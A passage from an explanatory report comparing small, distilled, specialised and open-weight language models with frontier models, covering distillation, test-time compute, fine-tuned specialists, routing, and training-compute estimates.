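In on-policy distillation, the teacher's grading gets worse as a long task goes on, although the method should suit such tasks because the student practises in situations of its own making. If the student opens the wrong file at the third step, the teacher has to judge every later step in a situation it would have avoided, against a history full of errors. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) measured this drift through perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to a text. The teacher's perplexity on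 the student's writing rose steadily during a task, and longer training did not fix it. *ATOD* (2026) describes the same problem in a 1.7-billion-parameter student doing simulated household chores.

Most of the proposed remedies let the teacher step in. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher sometimes replaces the student's next action with its own, with a probability that depends on how much the two disagree. In *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter teacher takes over for five turns from states that a 1.7-billion-parameter student has reached. The gain was largest in ScienceWorld, the one of five simulated environments where the untrained student had done worst.

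*Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) replayed the student's attempts, corrected a single action where teacher and student strongly disagreed, and let the student continue alone. Good corrections brought its later actions closer to what the teacher would have done. This suggests that some failures on long tasks come from a few bad decisions, and that the student could have carried on if those had been corrected.

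Separate projects describe the same drift, and compounding errors would be expected to cause it. However, each study promotes its own remedy, which gives the researchers a reason to emphasize the problem. It is less clear whether the drift is as severe in a 30-billion-parameter student as in one with 1.7 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning can make a student more reliable after distillation, but it helps little when a model almost never completes a task, because the model earns hardly any rewards to learn from. Raoof and colleagues applied it directly to Qwen3 8B, and the average score on their three main tests rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. When they first distilled the model on examples from GLM-4.7, it started at 15.1% and reinforcement learning raised it to 21.7%. Lambert sees distillation's main use today as starting a model off in a new domain before a much longer process of refinement.

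### Unfamiliar tasks and broad facts

A student model tends to learn the skills shown in its training examples rather than everything its teacher can do. Raoof and colleagues varied the source of the tasks but kept the same teacher, GLM-4.7, which can both repair software and work in a terminal. After 10,000 examples of repairing software, the student solved 32.3% of the SWE-Bench sample and 6.4% of Terminal-Bench. When the tasks were questions from a forum for computer users, it solved 13.3% of the SWE-Bench sample and 10.9% of Terminal-Bench.

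Narrow training can make a model worse at other tasks. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 18,000 examples scored 37.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 13.2% for its base model. But its score on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, fell from 11.7% to 3.7%, while its score for calling software tools correctly more than doubled. A broader mix of tasks makes such losses less likely, as the 32-billion-parameter model's gains on unseen tests show.

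Distilled mathematical skill transfers well to similar new problems. Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B. Its score rose from 15% to 69% on AIME 2024, which they had used to choose the data, and from 2% to 43% on a Harvard and MIT competition, which they had not.

On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, many of which need specialized knowledge, the same model's score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. None of the eight reasoning models in that comparison scored higher than the original. Scores this low may be mostly guesswork, so they are weak evidence alone, but they are consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 findings on factual accuracy and with the limit on how many facts each parameter can hold. A million worked solutions also contain few of the facts that might be needed to answer a question about an obscure subject,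 so even a student model with spare capacity would have little chance to learn them.

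## Experiments that give small models more computing time

Distillation changes a small model's parameters. Someone who can't retrain a model can instead let it do more computation on each question, which researchers call test-time compute. With enough test-time compute, a small model can sometimes match a much larger one that answers only once.

The simplest method is longer reasoning, in which the model writes more working before it answers, or revises its answer afterwards. In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same question many times, and a selection method such as a majority vote, software tests or a model's score picks one attempt. In verifier-guided search, a second model trained to judge partial solutions scores each step as the small model writes it. The software keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions, drops the rest, and has the small model continue each remaining one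 in several ways.

To reach the same accuracy, longer reasoning tends to need fewer tokens than voting, but the model has to write one long answer in order, while the separate attempts used in voting can run side by side. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster with a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems.

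### What more attempts can find

If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This chance can be high even when p is low. For example, it is about 92% when p = 0.05 and k = 50. If p = 0, it is zero for any k.

This formula applies to a single task, not to a benchmark average. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per try of solving each task in half of a benchmark, and never solves the rest. Its average is 5%, for which the formula gives 92% after 50 tries, but the model will solve only about half of the tasks. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that *coverage*, the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt, rises towards 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of tasks that the model never solves. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 solved 31%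 of a set of logic puzzles with one try and 78% with 32. If it had had a 31% chance on every puzzle, 32 tries would have solved practically all of them.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the share that Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma solved at least once rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the problems even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they were trained on less code.

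Repeated failures can't prove that p, a model's chance of solving a task in one try, is exactly zero. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed every run on 59% of 263 tasks, with 6 to 31 runs per task. But an agent that can solve a task one time in ten still has a 43% chance of failing eight runs in a row. For a user with a limited budget, a tiny p is little better than zero. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average needs about 6,900 tries to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

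### Recognizing a correct attempt

High coverage is of little use without a way to tell which attempt is right. When Brown and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 a set of mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then used majority voting and a scoring model to choose the final answer. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems solved. Majority voting can't pick out a correct answer that appears in only 1% of attempts.

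Automatic checks work better, but most are imperfect. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Programs from weaker models failed more often. Suppose 5% of a weak model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the ordinary tests. A user who keeps trying until a program passes will get a correct one half the time, whatever the budget, so a stronger model that is right 60% of the time on its first try will stay ahead. When Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

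Small models are poor judges of their own work too. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared 9-billion-parameter models with the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on two sets of command-line tasks. They had Qwen3.5 9B attempt each task 32 times, then asked different models to read the records and pick the best attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | TBLite (easier) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) |
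|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, one attempt | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| 32 attempts, Qwen3.5 9B picks | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 picks | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| 32 attempts, perfect pick | 85.0 | 56.2 |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8 | 62.3 |

With a perfect judge, the small model would beat a single attempt by GLM-5.2 on the easier set. When it judged its own attempts, it fell well short on both sets. On one task it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, although only one had worked. The judges could only read the records, and Suvarna and colleagues suggest that a judge that could run its own tests might do better.

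Models can also use extra computation to judge answers. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had models choose among 128 of their own answers. More computation made the choices less random, but after a certain point a systematic bias remained. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed this bias.

### Small and large models at equal computation

A dense 1-billion-parameter model can make 405 attempts with the computation that a dense 405-billion-parameter model uses for one attempt of the same length. Checking the attempts takes further computation. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the total as roughly k(C_p + C_v) + C_o, where k is the number of attempts, C_p is the computation needed for one attempt, C_v for checking it and C_o for coordinating the process. If checking an attempt takes as much computation as making it, the small model can make only about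 half as many attempts with the same total computation.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, made the comparison that started much of this research. They gave one of Google's PaLM 2 models extra computation on mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times as large that answered once. They counted training as well as use, so the small model could spend on its answers everything that it had saved in training. It could use

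M + 3(M − 1) / R

times its normal computation per answer, where M is the ratio of the two models' sizes and R is the number of tokens written in use divided by the number seen in training. With M = 14, the allowance is about 258 times normal for a lightly used model (R = 0.16) but only 16 times for a heavily used one (R = 22).

Small models given extra computation generally did better than the larger model on easy and medium problems, or when the models were lightly used. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, where extra attempts helped very little. Matching the method to a problem's difficulty also reduced computation by up to three-quarters compared with plain repeated sampling.

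These results favour the small model in two ways. Snell and colleagues had trained it specially to revise and judge solutions, and they did not count the computation used to sort the problems by difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts at each problem. Someone choosing between two existing models also saves no training computation by picking the small one, so a fair comparison lets it generate 14 times as much text as the large one.

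*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when allowed 512 attempts and a verifier, up from 26.0% with one ordinary answer. Llama 3.1 405B scored 71.4%. On AIME 2024, a harder set of competition problems, the small model solved three of 30 problems (10.0%) and the large one solved seven (23.3%). The 3-billion-parameter Llama, however, beat the 405-billion one on both tests.

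Liu and colleagues tried several verifiers, the largest with 72 billion parameters, which weakens the claim that size doesn't matter. Reading a token with that verifier takes about 72 times as much arithmetic as writing one with the 1-billion-parameter model, and their comparison of computation doesn't list the verifier separately. The large model was also easier to beat than the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, which scored 94.8% and 79.2% on the same two tests.

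Other comparisons at equal computation disagree, partly because they measure different things. Brown and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three sets of mathematics problems, while the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the model's attempts is correct, which assumes a perfect judge to pick out the correct one. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) measured accuracy, and its best 8-billion-parameter set-up was about 13% less accurate than a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same computation. Quantization may have hurt the smaller model more, so its true disadvantage could be smaller.

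Counting only arithmetic also understates the computing resources that small models need. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's cache of the text so far, and a small model's cache is large for its size. Qwen3 0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 gigabytes. Qwen3 32B has over 50 times as many parameters, but its cache for the same number of tokens takes up only 8 gigabytes. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, converted this memory traffic into equivalent arithmetic. For Qwen3 models below about 14 billion parameters, they found it better to use extra compute for a bigger model than for longer reasoning or more attempts. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7 billion.

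A quantized 14-billion-parameter model still fits on an ordinary gaming card, so these thresholds rule out only the smallest models. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), which measured running time and energy, also supports some use of repeated sampling. It found that eight attempts by a smaller model could match or beat one attempt by a 32-billion-parameter coding model while using less time and energy.

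### Comparisons in dollars

Customers pay list prices, which can be much higher for frontier models than for cheap ones. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.07 for one agent task with DeepSeek V3.2 and $0.63 with Claude Opus 4.6, so nine attempts with DeepSeek cost as much as one with Claude. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of a set of real software issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But they counted an issue as solved if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's tests, and a programmer with a new bug rarely has such tests in advance.

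*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the cost of every step, including the choice between attempts. It compares five cheap models, each given up to four times its normal token allowance, with a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 on 350 tasks. The cheap models are not small (Qwen3-Next, for example, has 80 billion parameters), so the study tests whether extra computation can substitute for a stronger model, rather than just for size. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best of the five on each kind of task. The table shows how many tasks it solved and the average cost per task.

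| Tasks | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra computation | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 46, $0.051 | 52, $0.176 | 57, $0.103 |
| Programming (100) | 99, $0.013 | 99, $0.027 | 93, $0.028 |
| Office-style work in apps (160) | 78, $0.020 | 82, $0.020 | 148, $0.097 |
| Command line (30) | 3, $0.307 | 3, $0.363 | 13, $1.930 |

In mathematics, Flash with extra computation solved fewer problems than Opus. It cost more than Opus at DeepSeek's peak price and less at the off-peak rate, which is about half as much. In programming, Flash scored 99 without extra computation, and Opus would have scored the same if the test system had not been missing a software library.

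How the models chose among their answers again made a large difference. In programming, each of the five models wrote three programs per problem and then chose one to submit. Together they submitted 376 correct programs out of a possible 500. Choosing by running the programs on the example cases printed with each problem would have given 453, and a perfect choice would have given 457. Many of the losses occurred because the judging step returned no usable choice, a fault that better software could avoid.

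### Large models gain as well

Comparisons often give the small model many attempts and the large one only one. Suvarna and colleagues gave 32 attempts on TBLite to both GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5 9B trained for command-line work. Coverage rose from 55.1% to 84.0% for Tmax-9B and from 72.8% to 92.0% for GLM-5.2, which narrowed the gap from 17.7 points to 8.0.

Liu and colleagues' results for the Qwen2.5 family on MATH-500 show a similar narrowing:

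| Model | One answer | With extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6% | 76.4% |
| 7B | 76.8% | 91.0% |
| 72B | 83.8% | 91.8% |

The gap narrowed partly because scores can't exceed 100%, and the largest model had only 16 points left to gain. Brown and colleagues' coverage curves better show what happens away from that limit. Within a model family, the curves had about the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, but smaller models' curves lay further to the right. If a small model needs 20 attempts to match one by its larger relative, it will therefore need about 200 to match ten. Extra attempts can make up for size at a roughly fixed rate, but only if the larger model doesn't get more attempts too. Raising every model's token limit likewise changed little in the UK's narrow cyber tests.

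### Tasks without an answer key

Much of the evidence for small models comes from mathematics problems with exact answers, which suit these methods unusually well. Software can pick the most common number from many attempts, but it can't choose among reports or business plans this way because no two good ones will match word for word. A wrong attempt at a mathematics problem does no harm, and the question usually contains the facts needed to answer it. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics partly because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already had the necessary knowledge.

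Extra computing time helps much less when a model lacks the knowledge a question requires. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without search tools. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them, and it made GPT-5 mini give more false answers. Extra time can also fail to help on puzzles that need little outside knowledge. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on finding words that fit spelling rules. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did no better with more reasoning, and the 14-billion-parameter model did worse.

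Agents' actions also have lasting effects, so an agent that has sent the wrong email can't discard the attempt and start again. Yang and colleagues therefore let the models compare several plans but carry out only one, and this lowered the five models' average score on app tasks by more than four points. Much of the drop came from models that failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so it is weak evidence of how well planning would work in a more reliable system. When Flash reviewed its own work every two steps, its score fell from 78 tasks to 55.

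Giving a small model more computing time works best when the model already succeeds sometimes, failed attempts do little harm, and there is a reliable way to check results, as with formal proofs and well-tested programs. Some dangerous tasks also meet these conditions. For example, someone building a software exploit can run each attempt on a private copy of the target and see at once whether it works.

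## Trials of specialised small models against frontier generalists

A company that needs the same job done thousands of times can train a small model for that job instead of giving it extra computing time on every attempt. Specialised small models have matched or beaten frontier models in law, medicine and data extraction, although the frontier models in these trials often had little help with the task.

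### How developers adapt a small model

Developers specialise a small model with the same training methods that built it. Continued pre-training uses text from one field, such as court opinions. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of the task, each pairing an input with the right output. Reinforcement learning suits tasks whose results software can check, such as writing database queries. Most of the specialised models below come from supervised fine-tuning.

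Updating every parameter takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many. A variant called QLoRA also quantizes the frozen weights. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained rank-8 adapters on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They could then run 25 specialists on one data-centre chip because the specialists shared the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model.

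Continued pre-training has added little in recent trials. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on about 80 million tokens of literature before fine-tuning it to extract facts from fiction. The extra pre-training raised its score by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *Lawma*, tested SaulLM 54B, a model with extra training on legal text, on questions about court opinions. It scored 47%, compared with 43% for the model it was based on and 40% for always choosing the most common answer.

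### Early verdicts in finance and medicine

In 2023 Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model on a mixture of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the model far outperformed existing models on financial tasks, and argues that general models could not replace specialised ones. A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's results with BloombergGPT's published results and those of much smaller models that other researchers had trained for a single task.

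| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks, but models trained on a single task kept large leads in headline classification and named-entity recognition. Training on one exact task often kept its value after a better general model arrived, whereas broad training in finance did not.

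Prompting also affected the results. On another set of financial questions, GPT-4 scored 68.8% with a plain prompt, about the same as the specialist's 68.9%, and 78.0% when told to reason step by step. In medicine, Microsoft researchers developed Medprompt, which combines worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a vote among several answers. GPT-4 used it to overtake Google's medically tuned Med-PaLM 2 on exam questions in late 2023.

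*LoRA Land* again reported a lead for specialists. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned ten models of up to about 8 billion parameters on each of 31 tasks, and the resulting 310 specialists beat GPT-4 by an average of 10 points. However, they deliberately used plain prompts with at most one example, and left out techniques such as Medprompt. They also scored some tasks, including writing database queries, by how closely the wording matched a reference answer, which favours models that have learned the references' style. Their employer, Predibase, develops software for running such specialists. The 10-point lead therefore shows what fine-tuning adds over a simple prompt to GPT-4, but is weak evidence of how specialists would compare with a well-prompted model of 2026.

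### Trials against newer models

Later trials have tested specialists against stronger generalists. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 260 classification tasks on US court opinions, such as deciding whether a ruling overturned a precedent. Christou and Tsoumakas tested relation extraction, which identifies how two people or things in a text are connected. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracting 26 contract fields, such as the parties and notice periods. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) tested them on sorting Reddit posts by mental-health condition.

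The table gives accuracy for court opinions and F1 for the rest, both out of 100. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and R is recall (the share of the right answers that the model finds).

| Task | Specialist | Training data | Specialist's score | Generalists' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | Lawma, 8B | 2 billion tokens of labelled cases | 87 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 78; GPT-4.5 76 |
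| Relation extraction | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Up to 200,000 examples | 83 | GPT-5.4 69; Claude Sonnet 4.6 66 |
| Contract fields | Olava Extract, size not given | 89,517 machine-made labels | 84 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 82; Claude Opus 4.6 82 |
| Posts about anxiety | Qwen2.5, 3B | 9,997 posts | 81 | Claude Sonnet 5 85; GPT-5.6 Luna 81 |

The specialist's best-supported win is in the court trial. The prompts closely followed the databases' definitions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, though the researchers did not tune them. Adding 15 examples did not help a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so examples might not have helped Claude much either. Lawma's largest leads probably came from the databases' labelling conventions. On the political direction of a lower court's decision, for instance, Claude did no better than always giving the most common answer, and Lawma scored 30 points higher. But Claude 3.7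 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and stronger models have since replaced it.

The relation-extraction trial gave the generalists less favourable conditions. They received the list of allowed labels but no examples, GPT-5.4 ran without extended reasoning, and failed outputs counted as errors. A 3-billion-parameter specialist that also received no examples scored 82, so examples in the prompt don't explain the gap. On a set of passages from fiction, the best specialist scored 75 and the generalists about 33. But GPT-4o had labelled that set, and 90 of its 137 labels were outside the intended list. Without those labels the scores were 76 and about 45, so part of the gap came from the specialist learning GPT-4o's mistakes. On biographies labelled by people, the lead was much smaller, at 92 to 83.

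Learning the required format explains part of the specialists' lead elsewhere too. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a tuned 27-billion-parameter model led frontier models by 15 to 20 points on a benchmark with 51 subcategories, but by only 7.4 points on real data. Tuning improved its choice of category by 8.7 points and its use of the permitted subcategories by 29.2 points. GPT-5 sometimes invented subcategories, an error that software would prevent without any training by restricting a general model's output to a fixed list.

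The contract result is close to a tie. Olava Extract's developer ran the trial on 24 contracts, with one run per model and no significance test. The generalists again had no examples. Lincoln and colleagues call the model small because it has few active parameters, but they ran it on two data-centre chips, so it may not fit on a consumer graphics card.

In the mental-health trial, the specialist lost to the stronger of the two generalists and narrowly beat the other, GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave an unusable label for 15% of posts. Specialists have done better at another medical task, questioning patients before they see a doctor. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters matched or surpassed GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on about 3,000 dialogues.

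Many of these jobs don't need a generative model. RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter text classifier, scored 83 on relation extraction after fine-tuning, and a similar classifier beat the 3-billion-parameter Qwen at recognizing posts about anxiety.

### When the specialist wins

Specialised models need a task that stays the same. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on cases from the Courts of Appeals, it scored 51.6% on Supreme Court tasks, compared with 82.4% for the version trained on cases from both courts. Covering several domains is less of a problem if developers know them in advance. Lawma handled all 260 tasks with little loss, and Christou and Tsoumakas's models lost only two to three points when they covered both fiction and general text. Requests that combine domains in ways the training data did not are harder.

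The number of labelled examples a specialist needs varies widely. A few hundred were enough to match or beat Claude on seven of ten legal tasks. In emergency triage, *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model disagreed with the reference labels in 42% of cases after training on 2,000 hospital records and in 36% after 10,000. Gains also depend on the starting model. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) found the largest gains in models that already followed the output format but often chose the wrong answer. One 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66% to 93% on 108 test questions, while the smallest models improved but remained limited.

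Those examples are easier to collect when the answers are easy to check. A frontier model produced the labels for Olava Extract and had to quote the contract text behind each answer. Software could then confirm that the quotation appeared in the contract, and other models judged the answer's quality.

High volume spreads the cost of training over more uses. If building a specialist costs F, and each document costs c_L with the large model and c_S with the specialist, the specialist pays for itself after F / (c_L − c_S) documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.187 per contract. Olava Extract cost $0.018 per contract when it processed all 24 at once and $0.147 when it processed them one at a time. If Olava Extract had cost $20,000 to develop, it would break even after about 118,000 contracts processed in batches of that size, or 500,000 processed one at a time.

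Unusual inputs are a specialist's main weakness. In Huynh and Pham's data, 69% of the posts from an anxiety forum contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. Deleting such words lowered the specialist's F1 from 81 to 56 and Luna's from 81 to 72. The specialist had apparently learned to rely on these words, so it would fail for the people an early-warning system most needs to find, who have not yet named their condition.

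A new generation of general models can also remove the specialist's lead. Huynh and Pham cite an earlier study of the same posts, in which fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 74 to 86. Claude Sonnet 5 now scores 85 without such training. The owner of a specialist can respond by fine-tuning a newer small model on the same labels. LoRA makes this cheap, but replacing BloombergGPT would have been far more expensive because Bloomberg had trained it from scratch.

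In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts a similar split in the market, with open models gaining share in repetitive automation and closed models dominating where one user keeps bringing new problems.

### Small models inside agents

An AI agent may call a language model dozens of times during a task, and many of those calls are repetitive. Belcak and colleagues argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models, by which they mean mostly those under 10 billion parameters, should handle most of them. Their argument has four main steps:

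1. Small models are already good enough at following instructions, writing code and calling tools.
2. An agent uses only a narrow part of a model's abilities and needs output in one strict format, which fine-tuning can teach.
3. Running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.
4. Agents can use different models for different calls, and the records of those calls provide training data.

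They propose that developers log an agent's calls, remove private data, group the recurring tasks, and fine-tune a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. They estimated that small models could take over 40–70% of the large-model calls in three open agent systems, according to *Exstill* (2026). They based this estimate on case studies and did not test the agents with small models handling those calls.

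One objection to specialised small models is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning and extra computing time can make up the difference, and that agents break problems into simple parts. The trials above support the point about fine-tuning. The point about computing time is weaker for models this small, because extra computing time often improves them less than extra parameters would. The problem also has to be broken up correctly, and Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that a large model may do this.

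Another objection is that a provider serving millions of customers can keep its chips busy, while chips running a specialist model may sit idle. Belcak and colleagues concede that this depends on the case. Olava Extract's costs illustrate the problem, as its price advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cheapest generalist, almost disappeared when it processed contracts one at a time.

### Routing between small and large models

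Routing software decides which model handles each request. In *IntroLM* (2026), the small model estimates its chance of success as a score between 0 and 1 while reading the prompt. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the request goes to the large model. A higher threshold makes the system more reliable but more expensive.

*AgentRouter* (2026) routes each step of an agent's work to a model, taking earlier steps into account because a poor result at one step becomes the input to the next. Across 2,400 runs in four kinds of task, it cut costs by 72% and lost less than 3% in quality. If a small model costs a twentieth as much per call as a large one and all calls are the same size, replacing the 40–70% of calls that Belcak and colleagues estimated would save 38–67%. Saving 72% would require replacing about 76% of calls, slightly more than they estimated.

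*Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 on three agent benchmarks and found that the cheaper model often cost more on a task because of long runs that ended in failure.

A router can also save money by accepting poor answers. In *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026), a confidence threshold of 0.5 kept nearly all requests on the small model, even when the model had no memory of the user's earlier conversations. Adding that memory improved its answers but hardly changed the routing, so confidence was a poor guide to whether the model had the facts it needed.

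Routing, or choosing which agents should handle a request, is a narrow classification task that general models can do badly. *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o on routing requests to agents in a catalogue, without giving it any training examples. A simple linear classifier trained on that catalogue scored about 30 F1 points higher than GPT-4o.

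## Records of how open-weight models are trained, and the causes of the lag

Small models can take over much routine work, but open-weight models of any size still reach most levels of general ability months after closed ones. Open-weight developers have less computing power, partly because the United States restricts chip exports to China. They may also learn less from paying customers, have fewer practice environments for reinforcement learning, and need time to rediscover methods that closed developers keep secret. Some companies don't publish the weights of their best models. Distillation from closed models shortens the lag, and people disagree most about its role.

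### Eleven times less compute for nearly the same score

Epoch AI's May 2026 table includes estimates of training compute for some models, so it is possible to compare models of about equal ability.

| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
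| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version (open-weight) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely |

K2.5 matches GPT-5 within the margin of error, but GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train. Better methods explain part of the difference. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 173 days before Moonshot released K2.5, so better methods should have cut the compute needed by a factor of 6^(173/365) ≈ 2.3. That leaves a factor of nearly five unexplained. To explain the whole difference, the compute needed would have to fall about 170-fold a year.

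The compute estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong. If OpenAI used a third as much compute as estimated, the unexplained factor would shrink from 4.9 to 1.6. But comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the May version of R1, whose estimates are firmer, gives a similar result. Their compute differs by a factor of eight, and three months of progress explains a factor of 1.6, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained.

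The sixfold rate may also be too low for developers who are catching up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, estimated in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, 173 days of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 to 7.0, leaving a factor of 3.1 to 1.6 unexplained. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model looks efficient by comparison. Grok 4 has the same effect in the table, since xAI used 86 times as much compute as Moonshot for a slightly lower score.

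Two other explanations concern K2.5 itself. Its ECI score may overstate its ability, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Moonshot may also have trained it on closed models' outputs. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation and synthetic data among the methods that compute totals often leave out. If a closed model wrote some of K2.5's training examples, the compute used to build that model would not appear in Moonshot's total.

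Closed developers may also use less compute than outsiders think. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the compute figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

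Kaplan's figure shows that outsiders' estimates for closed models can be far off in one direction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But Anthropic can't see its rivals' records, and it benefits from looking efficient. Kaplan's figure doesn't show that Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is too high, since that estimate is already below 10²⁶. Kaplan's figure is also only an upper limit, and 10²⁶ is 17 times K2.5's total.

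### Experiments and rediscovery

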